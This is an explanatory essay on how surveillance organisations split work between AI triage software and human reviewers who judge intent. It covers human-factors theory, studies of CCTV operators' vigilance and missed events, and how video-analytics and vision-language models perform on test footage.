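# Dividing surveillance and threat assessment between AI triage and human judgement

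## What is divided between machine and person

Surveillance produces more material than people can review. Cameras record around the clock, messages arrive at all hours, and a large online service has far more accounts than staff. Organisations that watch such material for signs of crime or violence increasingly let software scan all of it and pass a small share to people, who decide what the behaviour means and whether it is a threat. Sorting the material by likely relevance in this way is called triage, a term from emergency medicine. The usual case for this division of labour rests on two independent claims, that machines scan better than people do and that people must be the ones to judge intent.

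A shopping centre's control room might have 300 cameras and two operators on the evening shift. Each camera supplies a feed, which is one continuous stream of material to watch. A message channel or a single account's activity is also a feed. If one camera shows a man who has been standing beside a jeweller's door for ten minutes, probably neither operator has noticed him. This ratio of cameras to operators is plausible. GovCIO Media's *No Blinking*, a trade-press article on surveillance by American government agencies, begins with a guard facing eight or ten camera pictures, then multiplies the cameras by ten, a hundred or a few thousand.

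Several questions about the man are easy to confuse. Does the picture show a person, and has the same person stayed for ten minutes? Is his presence relevant, given that people stand near doors all day? What is he trying to do? Is he dangerous? What, if anything, should the staff do about him?

Camera footage can more or less establish whether a man is present and how long he has stayed, but it cannot establish his intent in the same way. Intent here means what a person is trying to bring about, as distinct from the movements or words that others can observe. A man waiting for his wife and a man counting how often the guard walks past look much alike from a ceiling camera. Threat assessment is a judgement of whether someone means harm, is able to do it and is likely to act. A man who wants to rob a jeweller but lacks the tools and the nerve poses little threat, despite his bad intent.

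Descriptions of surveillance software often conflate these questions. An American intelligence research agency funded the Deep Intermodal Video Analytics project to raise real-time alerts when software recognised certain activities. GovCIO Media's examples include a person getting out of a vehicle, someone abandoning a package, two people exchanging an object and someone carrying a firearm. These are all physical actions, but the project's manager promised the ability to detect "potential threats". Two people exchanging an object may be completing a drug sale or returning an umbrella, so a person or a machine still has to judge whether the exchange is a threat. Text requires the same judgement. "I'm going to kill you" means something different in a message to a former partner than it does among friends playing a video game.

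### Measuring the machine's part

Once the shopping centre installs scanning software, the two employees go from being operators, who watch feeds directly, to being reviewers, who assess alerts, the items that the software passes to a person. Typically the software gives each item a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen.

Four quantities describe how well this works. In an invented example, the software cuts one day's footage into 100,000 short clips, and 20 of them show a real incident.

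- The base rate is the share of all items that are real incidents: 20 in 100,000, or 0.02%.
- The hit rate is the share of real incidents that the software flags. If it flags 15 of the 20, the hit rate is 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. If it flags 1,000 of the 99,980 harmless clips, the rate is about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are real incidents: 15 of 1,015, or about 1.5%.

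The software wrongly flags only 1% of harmless items, but on this day those 1,000 false alarms make up more than 98% of what the reviewers see. A low false-alarm rate therefore does not mean that most flags are correct.

All four figures depend on what counts as a real incident, which depends on what the software is meant to detect. If the man is waiting for his wife, the alert about him is a false alarm for software meant to find robbers, but a hit for software meant to find people who linger at a shop door for more than five minutes. A vendor's hit rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the vendor counted as a hit.

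### Dividing work by comparative strength

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is a standard reference for the idea of giving each job to whichever party does it better. Ten psychologists wrote it as a plan for research on American air traffic control, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. They compared people with the machines of their day and drew up two lists.

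| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
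| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Later writers nicknamed this table MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. The table comes close to describing how a modern control room divides its work. The machine watches 300 feeds, because that is routine and means doing many things at once, and a person works out what the man at the door wants, because that takes judgement. Fitts and colleagues wrote that where a task needs a person's highest abilities, "man is essentially a one-channel computer", and the only way round the limit is to add more people. They also thought people were poor monitors, liable to boredom in long quiet stretches.

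The group attributed judgement largely to memory. An experienced controller facing an emergency not quite like any he has seen draws on similar cases, including some he has only heard about. No machine of 1951 could do this, but the group hedged the comparison because nobody could foresee what machines people would later build. They also admitted that some of their statements about human capacity were little better than informed opinion.

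The hedge was wise, because entries can change columns. Perceiving patterns was in the human column in 1951, but GovCIO Media describes early work in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, that trained machines to pick out a type of vehicle or a person carrying a weapon in still images. Judgement could change columns too, so its place as a human strength in 1951 is weak evidence about who should do the judging now. The general idea of dividing work by strengths has lasted, however. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) still defines such collaboration as a partnership in which people and AI systems coordinate "complementary strengths" and each contributes what it does best.

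A two-column table is also limited to two answers for each job. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a finer scheme for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

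In the shopping centre, information gathering would have a low degree of automation if an operator steered the cameras by hand, and a high degree if software steered them and picked the pictures. For analysis, the software might only draw a box around the man, or it might estimate how unusual his behaviour is. At the decision stage, it could list possible responses, recommend one, or choose one and give the reviewer half a minute to object. To carry out the decision, a reviewer might telephone a guard, or the software might lock the jeweller's door by itself. The two employees could have a lot of control at one stage and almost none at another.

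The scheme also exposes an ambiguity in the common reassurance that "a human makes the final decision". Working out what the man is trying to do comes before choosing a response, so in this scheme it belongs mostly to analysis. An organisation can leave every decision to people and still let the machine judge intent, by sending the reviewer an alert labelled "suspected robber". The reviewer may then decide whether to call the police without any person having considered what the man was doing there.

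### The objection that the human task changes

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject allocating work by asking whether people or machines do each task better. They argue that this method assumes a machine can take over one piece of human work and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, the important effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the work left to them is no longer the work the designer compared with the machine's.

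The man at the door is an example. An operator working without software who happens to be watching that entrance may have seen him arrive with a woman, kiss her goodbye and settle down to wait. A reviewer working with software opens a twenty-second clip of a stranger standing still, with a red box around him and 40 more clips in the queue. Both are nominally there to say what the man is up to, but the reviewer hasn't seen the preceding ten minutes and has a hint from the machine that something is wrong.

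Fitts and colleagues anticipated much of this in 1951. They warned that nobody can make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it, so they doubted that a person could sit idle beside an automatic system and then take over. They also noted that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. In a control room, the equivalent skill would be knowing what an ordinary evening looks like. Operators learn this by watching ordinary evenings, but reviewers, who see only what the software has selected, may not. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made a similar point about industrial plants, where automating a process can expand the problems with the human operator that it was supposed to remove.

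More of the older approach survives this objection than its tone implies. Parasuraman and colleagues, who want a basis for deciding what to automate, accept that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it. Whoever buys a system for the shopping centre must still specify whether the software will display a score or may lock a door. Dekker and Woods would replace "who does what" with the question of how to make people and machines "get along together", which is a good question but does not by itself settle the specification. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes something like a middle course. It keeps allocation but treats it as a search among trade-offs, in which trust, ethics and cooperation count alongside who performs which action.

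The objection does rule out multiplying accuracy rates from separate studies to predict how well software and people will perform together. Suppose that software flags 75% of incidents in a test, and that people in a separate experiment read intent correctly in 80% of clips. Multiplying these rates gives 60%, but the share of incidents that the combination catches and correctly interprets could be higher or lower. The people in the experiment had no queue and no red box, and the software would have chosen different clips. The only way to learn the real figure is to measure how reviewers perform when working with the software's alerts.

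### Why people, for intent?

People with quite different views can agree that "a human must judge intent". They may mean that people are more accurate, that people can obtain context the machine lacks, or that someone must be answerable for the judgement. Different facts would count against each of these claims.

The claim about accuracy is that people shown the same material as software will more often be right about what the person on the screen was trying to do. It comes directly from the 1951 table, which treats judgement as applying stored experience to a case that is partly new. Anyone who leaves judgement to people for this reason alone should stop doing so if software becomes the better judge, just as they would for arithmetic. Testing the claim requires cases in which somebody knows what the person intended, and those are harder to find than cases in which somebody knows that a person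 was standing by a door.

Context is a different sort of advantage because it doesn't require superior insight. The reviewer can radio the guard, who may recognise the man as the jeweller's brother or can walk over and ask him. A reviewer who reads a silent clip no better than the software does might still be the right one to decide, because they can find out more. Fitts and colleagues made this argument more generally when discussing how to divide decisions between pilots and ground controllers. They wrote that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, and close to where the information arises. The pilot knows about the ice and the remaining fuel, and the controller knows about the traffic over a wide area. In the shopping centre, this principle may favour the guard at the door over the reviewer upstairs. It gives no special standing to a reviewer in another city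 who has only the clip, and it would favour the machine if the machine had better access to relevant records.

On the answerability view, if the staff detain the man, there must be a person who can explain the decision to him and take the blame if it was wrong. Even a more accurate machine could not fill that role. Laws that reserve certain judgements for people address a related concern. Vats and colleagues write of partnership between people and AI, but they define collaboration as working towards a shared goal without "joint accountability", which leaves the people accountable.

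Those who argue from answerability must also consider how much control the answerable person has. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), which concerns how much of a control task to automate, warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic choice, especially where society still holds those people responsible for the outcome. In the shopping centre, the reviewer's name goes on the incident report even if the software supplied a complete accusation rather than just a clip.

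## How well people watch many feeds at once

Any claim that machines scan better than people depends on how well people do unaided, which no single figure can describe. How much an operator misses depends on the number of feeds, the operator's other work, the time already spent watching, and whether the operator expected that kind of event. Most miss rates come from laboratories because researchers there know how many incidents the footage contains. Nobody has that count for a working control room, because incidents that no operator notices are not logged.

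### The number of feeds

In 1973 Tickner and Poulton published an experiment on watching prison cameras. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) report in *Looking for trouble* that the participants in that experiment detected 83% of suspicious events on 4 monitors, 84% on 9 and 64% on 16. The figures don't show where between 9 and 16 monitors detection began to fall. They also include no score for a single monitor, so they don't show how many of the events were simply hard to see.

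Later guidelines advise giving one operator no more than 16 feeds, or nine if the pictures contain a lot of movement. Tickner and Poulton's participants missed a third of events when watching 16 feeds, but those pictures were full of movement, so the limit of nine would apply. Many operators would set the limit lower. In interviews that Stainer and colleagues cite, 82% of operators were confident only up to 16 screens, and half felt comfortable with up to four.

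Real workloads are much higher. A survey of 11 control rooms, also cited by Stainer and colleagues, found between 27 and 520 cameras per operator, with up to 175 feeds on display at once. The shopping centre, with 300 cameras and two operators, falls within that range.

Cameras per operator is a slightly misleading ratio, though, because an operator may be unable to see most of the feeds at a given moment. Even an alert operator will miss an incident on a feed that isn't on display. Gill and Spriggs (2005), in *Assessing the impact of CCTV*, evaluated British camera schemes for the Home Office, the interior ministry. One control room in their study had ten monitors for 148 cameras. Where cameras were static (fixed in one direction), between 13 and 17 of them typically shared a monitor.

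It is also unclear whether feeds are the right thing to count. In *On the Factors Causing Processing Difficulty of Multiple-Scene Displays*, Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2017) showed people photographs of city streets, either singly or in grids of four or nine. Each display alternated with a version missing one object, such as a van or a chimney. A quarter-second blank screen between the two versions hid the flicker that would have revealed the change. Participants had four and a half minutes to find the change, a limit set because some changes in the nine-photograph grids had gone unnoticed for more than five minutes in pilot trials.

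More photographs made the search slower, but in a further experiment the total amount of visual information accounted for the difference, whether it was spread over several photographs or packed into one. People also found a prominent object missing from a grid of nine photographs faster than a marginal one missing from a grid of four. When they knew in advance which photograph would change, they did as well as if it had been the only one on the screen.

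Taken at face value, these results mean that nine empty corridors could be easier to watch than four market squares, and that capping the number of feeds at 16 is at best a rough way to limit how much activity an operator has to follow. They also mean that an operator who knows where to look can avoid most of the added difficulty of a large display. The experiments used still photographs in which objects disappeared, not footage of people doing things, so they can't show how often operators in a control room would miss something. But they do separate causes that Tickner and Poulton's figures leave mixed together.

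### Other work at the same time

Operators usually answer telephones, listen to radios and write up logs while they watch, and any of these tasks can make them miss something on a screen.

Psychologists distinguish two effects that could cause such misses, and a single phone call can cause both. Dual-task interference is a drop in performance on one task while a person is doing another. In a typical experiment, a person has to respond to two signals in quick succession, and the second response is late. A common explanation is that people can choose only one response at a time, so the second choice has to wait, although some psychologists think the two tasks share a limited capacity instead. A switching cost is the slowing and extra errors just after a person switches tasks. It tends to appear even when the person knew the switch was coming.

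In experiments of this kind the delays are usually fractions of a second, which would seldom make an operator miss a robbery. An operator who looks away to type a log entry loses more time than that. Two people can exchange a packet in a couple of seconds, so the operator can miss it altogether, whereas a laboratory signal continues until the participant responds.

Gill and Spriggs had fieldworkers sit in control rooms for 462 hours and count the incoming calls. The police called 92 times, or about once every five hours. Shops and pubs also called, but operators were still interrupted much less often than people in the laboratory demonstrations, where a second signal follows the first within moments.

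Even occasional interruptions can be long. One operator told the fieldworkers they had spent half an hour watching someone being beaten up while trying to reach the police dispatchers, before finally dialling 999, the public emergency number.

Unlike a laboratory signal, a radio message can also help the watcher decide where to look. Six of the 13 control rooms had police radios that operators could hear but not speak on, and three more had two-way links. Across all the rooms, operators learned of 38 incidents by overhearing the police radio, nearly a third of all the monitoring that the police prompted. One operator called the radios "our eyes and ears really". So an extra task can take attention from the screens and still improve what operators find on them, if it provides information about the same streets.

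### Time on watch

The best-known limit on watching is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Research on it began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who missed more submarines in the Bay of Biscay as their patrols wore on. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on the alertness of tank crews and similar teams, describes how the psychologist Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a simulated radar display. His subjects' accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In many later experiments the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. The common claim that everyone fades after 20 minutes presumably comes from results like these.

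What fades is often not the ability to tell a signal from everything else. Psychologists separate two quantities here. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes signals from harmless events, and the criterion is how much convincing the person needs before reporting one. The standard measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), compares the hit rate with the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

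Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose an operator starts the evening by reporting 84% of real incidents and 16% of harmless events. These convert to about 1 and −1, and d′ is the difference between them, about 2. An hour later the operator reports 69% of incidents and 7% of harmless events. These convert to roughly 0.5 and −1.5, so d′ is still about 2. The operator now misses nearly twice as many incidents because the criterion has moved, but can still tell incidents from harmless events as well as before.

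According to the National Academies review, a substantial number of studies found this pattern. One possible reason is that people learn during the session how rare the signals are and become reluctant to report one. This is a reasonable response, and it differs from becoming drowsy. People seem to lose sensitivity only in very demanding tasks, such as those where signals are hard to make out, background events come quickly or the watcher has to hold things in memory. Watching a dark street on a Saturday night may well be that demanding, but this is an analogy with much simpler displays.

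The evidence is less consistent for displays with several sources. Jerison had people monitor three displays at once and found a steep decline in performance that began with the first signal. Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed many signals throughout. The review suggests that training might reconcile such results, because in one experiment people who had practised a detection task until it became automatic showed no decline.

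Working CCTV operators vary in the same way. Barry Norton, of the video-software company Milestone Systems, argues for AI video analysis by stating that concentration can begin to decline after 20 to 30 minutes. He then cites a study in which, he says, 42 professional operators detected only around half of the target behaviours in a 90-minute video. As a group, the operators' performance did not decline during the video, although a reader of Norton's account would naturally conclude that it did.

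The study is *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015). The researchers asked 42 full-time operators to watch video for four types of behaviour, and found no decline in the sample as a whole. They then added 31 novices and divided the operators into generalists and specialists, according to the surveillance they did at work. The novices and generalists got worse over time, while the specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved. The flat average for the 42 operators therefore seems to have hidden a decline among the generalists and an improvement among the specialists. The 50% detection rate that Norton quotes appears alongside the full sample of 73, which includes the novices, and false alarms were also high.

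It is hard to say why the specialists improved. They were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so they may have differed in selection, training or motivation, all of which Donald and colleagues discuss. The footage came from asset protection in heavy industry, and it may have suited some people's experience better than others'.

Donald and Donald (2015), in *Task disengagement and implications for vigilance performance in CCTV surveillance*, looked for outward signs that the 73 participants had stopped attending to the video. Almost a quarter disengaged within the first 30 minutes, while a third showed no sign of disengaging in the full 90 minutes. Most alternated between attending and disengaging. Those who disengaged detected less, but it isn't clear which caused which, since people who are doing badly may also lose interest.

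A 20-minute rule therefore does not hold for everyone, and it may also direct attention to the smaller problem. Changing operators every 20 minutes would presumably help the generalists and the novices, but it would not fix a task on which people miss half of what they are looking for. Adams's results also suggest this, since the observers missed a lot even though their performance hardly declined.

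### Unexpected and rare events

In the experiments so far, people knew roughly what they were looking for. People can also miss something plainly visible because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In the classic demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video while a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the game. Of 192 viewers, 46% did not notice the person walking through.

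Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, adapted this to surveillance. They told 84 infantry personnel with CCTV experience, and 87 civilians without any, to imagine they were responsible for securing an outdoor location. Each watched a single screen and described anything threatening aloud, as if to a colleague on the ground. The footage showed four people in an alleyway pushing each other about and apparently doing a drug deal, while one of them stole a bicycle. Half a minute in, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. For some participants she put down a suspicious parcel, looked into the camera and left, while for others she wore a pirate's hat and eye patch and had a parrot on her shoulder.

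The researchers asked 20 other people to look out for her, and all 20 found her, so she was not hard to see. The share of the 171 participants who missed her depends a good deal on what counts as noticing.

| How the researchers measured it | Missed her, all participants | Missed the woman with the parcel | Missed the pirate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire afterwards, correct description needed | 66% | 55% | 79% |
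| Questionnaire afterwards, any mention of a background figure | 39% | 24% | 54% |
| Spoken commentary, correct description needed | 80% | 70% | 89% |
| Spoken commentary, any mention of a background figure | 57% | 54% | 60% |

The strict and lenient counts differ because some people saw somebody but described the person wrongly, such as one who reported a man with a saxophone. Näsholm and colleagues give the 66% as their main result, but for surveillance the spoken commentary is arguably the better measure, because a guard can't act on something the operator remembers only when prompted by a questionnaire. In the commentary, more than half of the people told to report threats didn't mention a stranger leaving a parcel. They were busy describing a fight and a theft at the time, so they may have noticed more than they had time to say. Real operators who talk to colleagues while watching are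 in much the same position.

Experience made no detectable difference. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and those with more than ten years' experience did no better than the rest. However, the soldiers had had fairly little practice. They monitored cameras for perhaps four to eight hours a month, which on the lower estimate came to an average of 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. They had also done it in military settings rather than alleyways. Full-time specialists might do better, though people who search images for a living also miss things. When Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into chest scans, 83% of experienced radiologists failed to report it.

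Time on watch made no significant difference to miss rates either. Some participants saw under two minutes of footage and others nearly 43, with the same events at the end. The long version mostly showed an empty alley, with 17 passers-by, so people may have let their attention drift and refocused when the pushing began. Another possibility is that inattentional blindness depends on where people's attention is, not how much they have left. If so, a fresh operator absorbed in one incident would be as likely as a tired one to miss a second incident.

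People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they know exactly what they are looking for. Näsholm and colleagues report that participants in a simulated luggage-screening task run by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner missed 7% of targets when half of the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Similarly, in the older vigilance experiments covered by the National Academies review, people detected a larger share of signals when signals came more often. People who had trained with frequent signals also continued to do better after signals became rare.

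Real incidents are much rarer than one in a hundred. In the invented day of footage used earlier to define the base rate, 20 clips in 100,000 showed an incident, which is 50 times rarer than the rarest condition in the luggage task. The trend can't safely be extended that far to estimate a miss rate. The luggage screeners also made a yes-or-no decision about every bag, whereas people watching a wall of monitors never look at many of the clips. Still, there is no obvious reason why extreme rarity would make people better at spotting incidents.

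Operators watching static cameras can go hours without spotting an incident. In three control rooms with static cameras, Gill and Spriggs recorded 17 incidents that operators spotted live on those cameras in more than 108 hours of monitoring, or about one every six hours. Rooms where operators could turn and zoom the cameras averaged over 100 incidents in 48 hours. An incident here means that an operator followed someone or something for at least a minute, for any reason, and only a third of incidents related to an identifiable offence. The low count for static cameras could reflect quiet places, unwatched screens or both. Operators found static cameras boring, and many cameras shared each monitor.

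### How operators choose what to watch

The evidence is that operators don't try to watch everything. If they did, the findings above would make live surveillance look close to hopeless. Stainer and colleagues fitted eye-tracking glasses to two police operators in Dundee during ordinary work, for 15 minutes in each of three shifts. The room received about 100 camera feeds and displayed them on a wall of 47 monitors. Each operator also had a spot monitor, a desk screen that showed one feed of their choice.

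Both operators spent more than 90% of their viewing time on the spot monitor in every session. In two of the three sessions, the more experienced operator never looked at the wall. When either operator looked at the wall, they did so for about one to four seconds, perhaps to check whether anything needed a closer look.

One operator changed feed every 27 seconds on average, and the other every 62. At those rates, going through 100 cameras would take between 45 minutes and an hour and three quarters, so an operator who watched them in order would be looking at the right place at the right time only by luck. The operators instead chose which cameras to watch, giving some that faced nightclubs no attention in the morning and afternoon and a large share of it at night.

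Stainer and colleagues infer that the operators were using their knowledge of what happens where in the city, and at which hour. That seems likely, and it fits the later finding that people who know which photograph will change can ignore the rest. But the eye-tracker recorded only what the operators looked at, not why. They may have looked where there were more people, such as outside a nightclub at night, or divided the city between them. Ninety minutes of recordings from two people in one room is also little evidence about operators in general.

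Other observations support the idea that much of an operator's skill lies in choosing which feed to watch. When judging intent from a single video, untrained people predict violence about as well as trained operators do. When Howard and colleagues showed people four clips at once, the viewers directed their gaze according to how suspicious each clip looked compared with the others. Gill and Spriggs found that operators identified 74% of incidents themselves, though the share ranged from 45% to 93% between control rooms. Police calls, shop radios and other outside prompts alerted them to the rest.

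Operators valued local knowledge highly. In three of the rooms, police officers did some of the monitoring, and the regular operators said this helped them a lot. One had learned from the officers which bench the local pimps used, and said that without this "we could just think they were anybody". Others relied on officers who had walked the streets to suggest where a suspect might have gone after leaving a camera's view. With such knowledge, operators can narrow their search before anything suspicious appears on screen.

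In most of the laboratory studies, participants watched places they had never visited, on feeds somebody else had chosen, with no radio and no colleague, so the results may understate what operators can do. The results may also overstate it, since participants often had clear pictures, frequent targets and few screens. There is no obvious way to work out the net effect, so a figure like 64% or 50% describes performance on a particular task and shouldn't be treated as the general human detection rate.

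Choosing feeds by expectation also has a drawback, because operators then find trouble mainly where they expect it. In one control room that Gill and Spriggs observed, 12 cameras on a residential estate made up 13% of the total but accounted for only 7% of the incidents that operators monitored. Quieter places may have fewer incidents, but operators also found them less interesting, knew less about their layout and crime problems, and received less information about them, while the shop and pub radios kept drawing attention to the town centre. An operator responsible for several towns admitted that the smaller ones got little attention on weekend evenings, but said "it's OK, because they are always recorded". Recordings were a poorer substitute than the operator implied, because operators could zoom in for a usable picture only during incidents they had spotted live.

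## How machines scan feeds, and what they find and miss

An operator with 100 feeds watches one or two at a time and uses knowledge of the town to choose which. Software can process every feed continuously, but what it extracts varies widely. A product sold as "AI video analytics" might only measure how much of the picture has changed, or it might produce a written description of the scene.

### Movement, objects and faces

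The simplest scanner subtracts earlier frames (still pictures) of a video from each new one to calculate what share of the picture has changed. It sends an alert when that share passes a set limit. It can't tell people from other causes of change, so headlights, a swaying branch or a spider on the lens can also set it off.

*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) describes a device that detects falls in older people's homes and uses a rule of this kind as its first filter. It has a microphone and a thermal camera, which records warmth, not light. The device saves a clip for further analysis when a sharp sound and some movement occur within two seconds of each other. Movement alone is enough if, in two consecutive frames, it covers more than 15% of the picture and exceeds three times the room's recent level. Junca and Junca acknowledge that a quiet, slow collapse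 in a busy room would not trigger the filter. Later stages could not detect that fall because they would receive no clip of it.

A line-crossing rule needs slightly more. Someone draws a line on the picture, perhaps along the top of a fence, and the software raises an alert when a moving object passes from one side to the other. If the line runs from point A to point B and the object is at point P, the software calculates

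(x_B − x_A)(y_P − y_A) − (y_B − y_A)(x_P − x_A)

The result is positive on one side of the line and negative on the other, so a change of sign means the object has crossed. The rule applies equally to a burglar and a caretaker, and any judgement about why crossing the fence matters came from the person who drew the line.

An object detector is a neural network trained on many labelled images. Given a frame, it returns a box for each object it detects, with a label such as "person" or "bag" and a confidence score. A second program, called a tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next and gives each object a number. In *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) run both on ten frames a second and draw each tracked object's box in its own colour.

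With tracking, the shopping centre can detect the man at the jeweller's door using a rule that raises an alert when one person stays in that area for five minutes. The rule depends on accurate tracking. If shoppers keep walking in front of him, the tracker may lose him and assign a new number each time he reappears. His ten minutes could then be recorded as three stays, each too short to raise an alert.

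Face matching is used to identify who someone is rather than what they are doing. The software finds each face in a frame and converts it into a list of numbers, using a network trained so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares the list with those of the people on a watchlist. It outputs a possible name with a similarity score, and raises an alert if the score is high enough. If the man at the door isn't on the watchlist, nothing he does there can trigger an alert. Staff can check these alerts more easily than alerts for loitering, because they can ask the person for identification.

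### Why unusual footage is not suspicious footage

Writing a rule for every kind of trouble is impractical, so researchers developed video anomaly detection, which flags footage that differs from what the software has learned as normal. In one common design, the developer trains a network only on ordinary footage. The network compresses each short stretch of video and tries to reconstruct it. It gets good at reconstructing scenes like those in its training footage and remains poor at others, so the size of the error can serve as a score:

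anomaly score = average over all pixels of (actual value − reconstructed value)²

An anomaly score measures how much a scene differs from past footage, not harm or intent. Writing for the Institute of Current World Affairs, Anna Gielas, a historian of science, gives the example of a railway platform. A crowd surging towards the edge at 7:35 in the morning is the usual commute, while one person drifting towards the same edge at noon is an anomaly. That person might be in danger, but a trainspotter standing there would get much the same score.

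Software that looks for unusual behaviour can miss crimes and flag harmless activity. A pickpocket who moves through the shopping centre at the same pace as other shoppers may not stand out, while a window cleaner on a lifting platform could be scored as highly unusual. Wani, Atito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cog-VADU* that footage of a running crowd may indicate panic in one setting and celebration in another.

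Training on normal footage also has a practical weakness. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Adaptive Multi-Stage Video Anomaly Reasoning* that the training footage covers only part of what is normal, so many researchers have turned to a method that also uses footage of real incidents. Annotators label whole videos as normal or abnormal without marking when anything happens. The training procedure divides each video into short segments and assumes that an abnormal video has at least one abnormal segment and a normal video has none. It then adjusts the network until the highest-scoring segments of abnormal videos score above those of normal ones.

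Scores from this second type of detector measure something closer to resemblance to the crimes in the training set. That makes a high score a better sign of suspicious, rather than merely unusual, activity, but the scores depend on which crimes were collected for training. *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two limitations that both types share. The detectors indicate when something happened but not what it was, and even a minor change of viewpoint can make them less accurate, so they might do worse if a camera is knocked slightly out of position.

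### Models that answer questions about video

A vision-language model takes images or video together with text and answers in text. It has been trained on a wide range of pictures and writing, so the buyer can describe an event in words instead of collecting examples of it.

Developers have set up AI models to scan video in several ways. *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026) takes one frame per second and asks a model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the frame shows fighting. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) has a model describe a video, then uses a separate text classifier to decide which label the description best supports. Covering a new kind of event only requires adding a label. *OmniEye* (Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2026) applies a model to police body-camera footage, with sound, in 30-second windows and stores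 the output in a searchable database. When an officer queries the database, the system must rerun the model on the relevant windows before citing them.

Most of these systems process only a sample of the frames. If a system takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a five-minute video, the frames are more than nine seconds apart, so a quick exchange can fall between them. Kim and colleagues report such a failure in their own method, which analyses the setting, the objects and the sequence of events separately. All three analyses classified one video as normal because the sampled frames had skipped the brief incident.

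In *SEEK-VAU*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by letting the model choose where to take more frames. The model starts with six frames spread over the whole video, then requests four at a time from intervals that might show the lead-up to an incident, the incident or its aftermath. It keeps at most 16 frames in use at once, to limit computation. This is a little like how the Dundee operators looked briefly at the wall of monitors, then spent long spells on the desk screen. The method still depends on the first six frames giving some hint of where to search.

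### Results on test footage

Researchers often report a detector's performance as AUC, the area under a curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing scores 50%. *Probe-VAD* (2026), a method that needs no training on surveillance footage, reached 86% on UCF-Crime, a widely used collection of real surveillance videos covering 13 kinds of crime and other incidents.

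A detector with a high AUC ranks footage well, but it can still do poorly at deciding whether each item is abnormal, which is what a control room needs. Kim and colleagues gave a model 32 frames from each UCF-Crime video, and its scores produced an AUC of 81.5%. When it had to label each video as normal or abnormal, it flagged only 51% of the abnormal ones. Their own three-part method raised this to 69% when an "abnormal" result from any one of its three analyses was enough to flag a video.

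Tests that report such decisions are therefore more informative here, and the table gives results from several. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Test | Model | Footage | Real incidents flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benschop and colleagues | Four open models, 4 to 8 billion parameters | Videos of fights and ordinary scenes | About 75–93%, inferred from accuracy | 8.5–24.5% of ordinary videos |
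| Cavasin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Single frames from crime videos | 25% | 6% of frames with no visible crime |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Whole videos from UCF-Crime | 51% | None |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Whole videos from UBnormal, a set of computer-generated scenes | 20% | 3% of flags |

The fight-detection results are the best in the table. Benschop and colleagues report accuracy of 82 to 86%, and the inferred hit rates assume that this is a simple average of the results for fights and for ordinary videos. On that assumption, the most accurate model, Gemma-3, caught about 93% of fights but wrongly flagged a fifth of ordinary videos. VideoLLaMA-3 was three percentage points less accurate overall and caught about 75% of fights, but it wrongly flagged only 8.5% of ordinary videos. Because fights are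 rare, many control rooms would prefer VideoLLaMA-3 for its lower rate of false alarms.

The test was also fairly easy. When the researchers split a video into several segments, they counted the model's answer as correct if it was right for any one of them. Fights also tend to be large and last a while, so they are visible in most of their frames. Benschop and colleagues conclude that such models show promise for simple tasks but aren't reliable enough for complex, autonomous surveillance.

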